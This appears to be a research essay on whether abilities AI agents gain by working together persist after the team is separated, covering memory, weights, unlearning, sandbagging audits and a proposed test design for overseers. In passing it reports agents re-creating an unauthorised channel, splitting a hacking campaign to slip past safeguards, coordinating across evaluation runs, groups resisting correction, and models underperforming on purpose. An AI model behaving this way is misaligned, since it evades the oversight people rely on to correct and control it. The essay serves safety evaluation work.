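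Clearing an agent's context or deleting its external memory can fail if the operator does only one of them. An agent in the AI Village whose context is cleared loses only what it hadn't yet written to its memory file. If the operator deletes only the file, an agent with an open session can rewrite it, and so can a partner that has read it. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) describes a case in which OpenAI cleared an unauthorised shared channel without noticing it, and the agents eventually re-established it.

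Restoring earlier weights is the only one of the five that undoes joint training. It removes the gain from the weights completely, because the earlier version never contained it, but it also discards anything else the agent has learned since. The restored agent can still open a skill file, and a student model already trained on the team's transcripts is unaffected.

An operator can be sure of removing a capability that one agent gained through collaboration by restoring its earlier weights, clearing its context and deleting every file it could open, because the agent is then identical to a copy saved before the collaboration.

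### Copies and reunions

Wiping one agent may still leave the ability in use elsewhere. Suppose the operator trained the patch-writer with its team and then used 20 copies of it on other projects. Resetting the original would not change the copies. If the team's gain was in a skill file instead, how widely the ability remains available depends on how many of the 20 can open that file.

Separated agents may also regain a capability when they work together again. The three agents with the coin flips each have a retention share of zero, but they can answer correctly every time if the operator reconnects them. The jointly trained pair in *Stronger-MAS* should likewise regain its planning skill if the operator saved both sets of weights and puts each agent back in its old role.

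Some gains don't require the original agents. Voting, for example, produces the same gain with any three copies of the same model, if their errors are independent, so an operator who deleted the original three could get the gain back with new ones. To remove it, the operator has to prevent copies from voting together, which is much harder than deleting a file.

Agents may also belong to different owners. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three levels of control. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations share an environment and agree on rules. In open environments, there is no central authority.

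An organisation that controls every agent can carry out all five endings. In a shared marketplace, an organisation can wipe its own patch-writer, but the log-reader may belong to another company and keep its notes. On the open internet, the organisation may not know which agents its patch-writer worked with. One concern Reid and colleagues list is that groups of agents could acquire "collective capabilities that no individual agent possesses and no principal sanctioned" (a principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for).

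### When no member has the ability

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) had already warned that groups of agents could develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". Anderson, who works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argued in August 2026 that many safety properties fail to compose, meaning that a group can lack them even when every member has them. Being unable to solve the coin problem does not compose, because the group can solve it even though no agent can alone.

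An overseer who tests each member of a team alone and finds no harmful ability can't conclude that the team is harmless. But if an ability exists only in the group, separating the members removes it for as long as they stay apart.

A recent incident shows how hard it is to tell whether splitting up a group would remove an ability. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, some of them used exploits that other agents had shared. Anderson thinks they might have failed otherwise. If so, the group was more capable than its members had been. But an agent that has read about an exploit can probably use it alone until its context is gone, so splitting up the group after the exploits were shared probably wouldn't have removed the ability from those agents.

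In another case, a hacking group had Claude break a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and give them to other Claude agents. The safeguards checked each task separately, so they didn't catch the campaign as a whole. The case doesn't show that the agents together could do anything that one agent without safeguards could not.

Other research argues more broadly that safeguards on individual agents are not enough to control a group. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that a group can resist correction even if each of its agents would accept it. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* reports that groups of models fell into conformity, deference to authority and behaviour resembling collusion without being instructed to, and that safeguards on individual agents could not prevent this. These findings concern how groups behave and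 don't show that they gain capabilities, because a group can behave worse than its members without being able to do more.

According to Anderson, the system cards (developers' reports on the testing of their models) published by late August 2026 contained only two kinds of multi-agent evaluation. One was Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses. The other was a set of basic capability tests in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.

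A week later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 compared teams with a single agent on 166 programming tasks. Each task was to rebuild a program from its documentation and a compiled copy, without seeing its source code. One team had five equal members who could send each other messages and share code. In the other, a lead agent could create any number of helpers.

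The team of five reached an average score of 0.6 in half the time the single agent needed. The lead agent with helpers was slower than the team of five but finished with the highest score. Both arrangements used more tokens to reach a given score, so the clearest benefit was speed. (As with the 45 agents that looked for security holes, it is hard to separate the effect of teamwork from that of a bigger budget.)

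These results include a solo score from before the agents worked together and a team score, which are two of the three numbers needed to calculate the retention share. Anthropic doesn't report the third, which would come from testing a team member alone on new programs afterwards. For agents with fixed weights, that score would depend on which notes and code the operator let them keep.

### Abilities that nobody recorded

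An ability is untracked if the agents' overseers have no solo score from before the collaboration and no record of what the agents shared. Suppose an overseer hears, after a team has split up, that the team may have been able to find security holes. The overseer tests the patch-writing agent alone, and the agent finds 5 out of 100 holes.

The patch-writer may never have been able to find more than 5, because the tester had the skill. It may instead have found 30 during the project and lost the ability when its session closed. Or it may still be able to find 30 with a skill file that it didn't open during the test. The overseer can't tell which of these is true.

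With AI agents, some of the missing information can be recovered. If the operator kept the starting weights and instructions, the overseer can run the old version now to get the "before" score, which would be impossible with people. Getting the team score requires rebuilding the team, and the record of what the agents shared can't be recreated if nobody saved it. The Fermat project would be easy to investigate in this respect, because its agents worked through shared records and a monitor reviewed each of their actions.

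Testing is harder still if nobody suspects a particular ability. The overseer could compare the former member with a fresh copy on, say, 200 skills. Even if the collaboration changed nothing, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about ten of them. Retesting those ten on new tasks would remove most of the false alarms, but it would not detect a gain in a skill missing from the list.

Some abilities go unused because nobody asks the right question. Anderson notes that current models rarely connect findings from different fields, even when they have learned both and can work out the connection when asked. In a team, another agent may ask. For example, the tester might find a kind of fault elsewhere and tell the patch-writer to check its own code for it, and the patch-writer might find it at once.

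If the patch-writer's weights never changed, it had that ability before it joined the team. Disbanding the team removes the question that prompted it, but any user who asks the same question can bring the ability back. A solo test would therefore show full retention if it included the question and a loss if it didn't, even though the agent is the same.

### Unlearned knowledge that returns

The closest evidence on whether removal lasts comes from unlearning experiments, in which developers train or edit a model to remove something from it. None of these experiments began with a capability that a model had gained in a team, but they are relevant to agents whose weights have changed through joint training or distillation, if the operator can't restore an earlier version.

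After unlearning, a model may fail every question about a topic, but it is hard to tell whether it has lost the knowledge or only stopped using it. Retraining the model on the same facts can't show which, because that would teach it the answers again.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used unlearning to remove a set of facts from a model, then retrained it on some of those facts and tested it on the others. They chose facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. If the model correctly recalls facts left out of the retraining, that knowledge must still have been in its weights.

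For facts the model had learned in its original training, this brief retraining restored accuracy to 88% of its level before unlearning. This figure somewhat overstates the recovery on multiple-choice questions, because a model can get some right by guessing, but most of the knowledge had clearly survived.

Deeb and Roger also found signs that unlearning looks more robust when the facts come from a later round of training. A capability from joint training would also be learned late, so it might be easier to remove than their main result suggests. But if joint training mainly taught the patch-writer when to use search algorithms it already knew, unlearning might suppress its habit of using them and leave the algorithms in place.

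In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested what should have been an ideal form of unlearning. They trained one model on everything and another without the unwanted material, then trained the first to imitate the second. The two ended up behaving alike, but the first could still relearn the unwanted skill quickly. A model's behaviour can therefore change a great deal while the underlying ability remains.

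The researchers then trained a new student, starting from random weights, on the outputs of a model after unlearning. The student learned the model's behaviour but not its hidden ability, and relearned the unwanted skill much more slowly. The student and its teacher did not share starting weights, so this fits the experiments on subliminal learning, in which traits passed most reliably between models that did.

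Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the existing model and repairing it by distillation:

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta\,\epsilon$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights after unlearning, $\epsilon$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets the size of the noise, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model the noise replaces. The damaged model then learns from the undamaged one's outputs. More damage makes the removal more robust but the repair slower. At the strongest setting, removal was as robust as retraining from scratch on filtered data and took 60–80% of the computation.

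The tests mainly covered small models and simple skills, such as removing multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The researchers also had to know which skill they were removing, so an operator who has never noticed that the team can find security holes can't use unlearning to remove that ability. Distilling the patch-writer into a new student model might still remove it by accident if the training text never uses it, but nobody would know whether it had.

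### Abilities that researchers hid

Elicitation means prompting or training a model to do as well as it can on a test. To test how well elicitation works, researchers have hidden abilities in models and then tried to recover them. Because they know the abilities are there, they can measure how much each method misses.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained strong models to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. Training these models on a few good demonstrations often recovered their full ability without the password. It could also recover abilities that the demonstrations didn't show, even ones locked with a different password. This is encouraging for an overseer who doesn't know exactly which abilities to look for.

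Prompting alone recovers hidden abilities less dependably than further training. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary password locks with a stronger lock that disrupts a model's internal activations. Prompting recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions with both locks, but on a programming task, only further training recovered it from the models with the stronger lock.

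*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the test more realistic by having one team hide models' abilities and another look for them. The second team couldn't reliably tell which models were deliberately underperforming. Training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored those models to full performance, but it sometimes improved models that weren't underperforming on purpose.

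That last result matters for former team members. If an overseer trains a patch-writer on a few examples and its score rises from 40 to 55, the patch-writer may have kept something from the team. But any copy of the same model might have improved as much. To find out, the overseer has to give the same training to a copy that never joined the team.

A locked ability is also different from a lost one. In the password experiments, the whole ability was in the model's weights by design. A patch-writer that depended on its partner's test results has no such ability to elicit, and extensive elicitation would at most teach it to work without those results.

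### A test that would answer the question

In a direct test, the operator would save the patch-writer's weights, instructions and files before the team forms, and test it alone with a fixed budget. One copy would then join the team, while another would practise alone with the same time and computation as a matched control. The operator would log everything the team shares, measure the team's score, and save the patch-writer again at the end.

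Every solo test needs new problems of equal difficulty and an agent that cannot reach other agents. According to Anderson, the UK AI Security Institute found that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had coordinated across evaluation runs through public code repositories. Access to other agents would spoil the result, even if the operator did not intend it.

Suppose the scores match the earlier example, with 40 before, 80 for the team, 60 for the former member and 55 for the control. The operator can make copies of the former member and, in each copy, clear one place where the gain may be stored. Clearing one place per copy may not be enough, because the same gain can be stored in two places. In the invented figures below, training adds 8 points and a debugging rule adds 12. The rule is stored in both a skill file and the open session.

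| What the operator clears or restores | Solo score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| Context | 60 |
| External memory | 60 |
| Weights | 52 |
| Context and external memory | 48 |
| Context and weights | 52 |
| External memory and weights | 52 |
| All three | 40 |

Clearing one place at a time would account for only 8 of the 20 points, because the other 12 disappear only when the context and the file are both gone. This method can also overcount. If training has taught the patch-writer to open a file it would otherwise ignore, clearing either the training or the file removes the same points, so adding the two losses would count them twice. With three places, running all eight combinations avoids both errors.

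The last row also checks the experiment itself. An agent with its original weights, no old context and no project files should score the same as the copy saved before the project, apart from random variation. If it scores higher by more than that, the operator has missed something, such as a backup of the notes.

The solo test removes both partners and rules, so the operator can add them back one at a time. For example, the operator can reunite the patch-writer with its old partners, then pair it with fresh copies of them instead. If a team made entirely of fresh copies also scores 80 under the same rules, the original team's advantage did not depend on what its members had learned.

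The last step is elicitation, in which the operator tries several prompts on the former member and the control, including the kind of question that a partner used to ask. If the weights have changed, the operator also applies unlearning to one copy of the former member, trains it on a few examples, and tests it on different problems. The operator gives the same training and test to a copy from before the collaboration. If the unlearned copy improves by 15 points and the earlier copy by 5, the extra 10 points suggest that something from the collaboration survived the unlearning.

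The tests also need many problems. With 100 problems per test, the difference between scores of 60 and 55 has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance could easily explain it. It would take nearly 800 problems per test for the same difference to be twice its standard error. Repeating the whole collaboration with new teams would matter even more, because one team may find a useful trick by chance that another never finds.

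To have any chance of catching an untracked ability, the operator should also test skills that nobody asked the team to practise, and choose them before seeing any results. For the repair team, finding security holes is an obvious choice.
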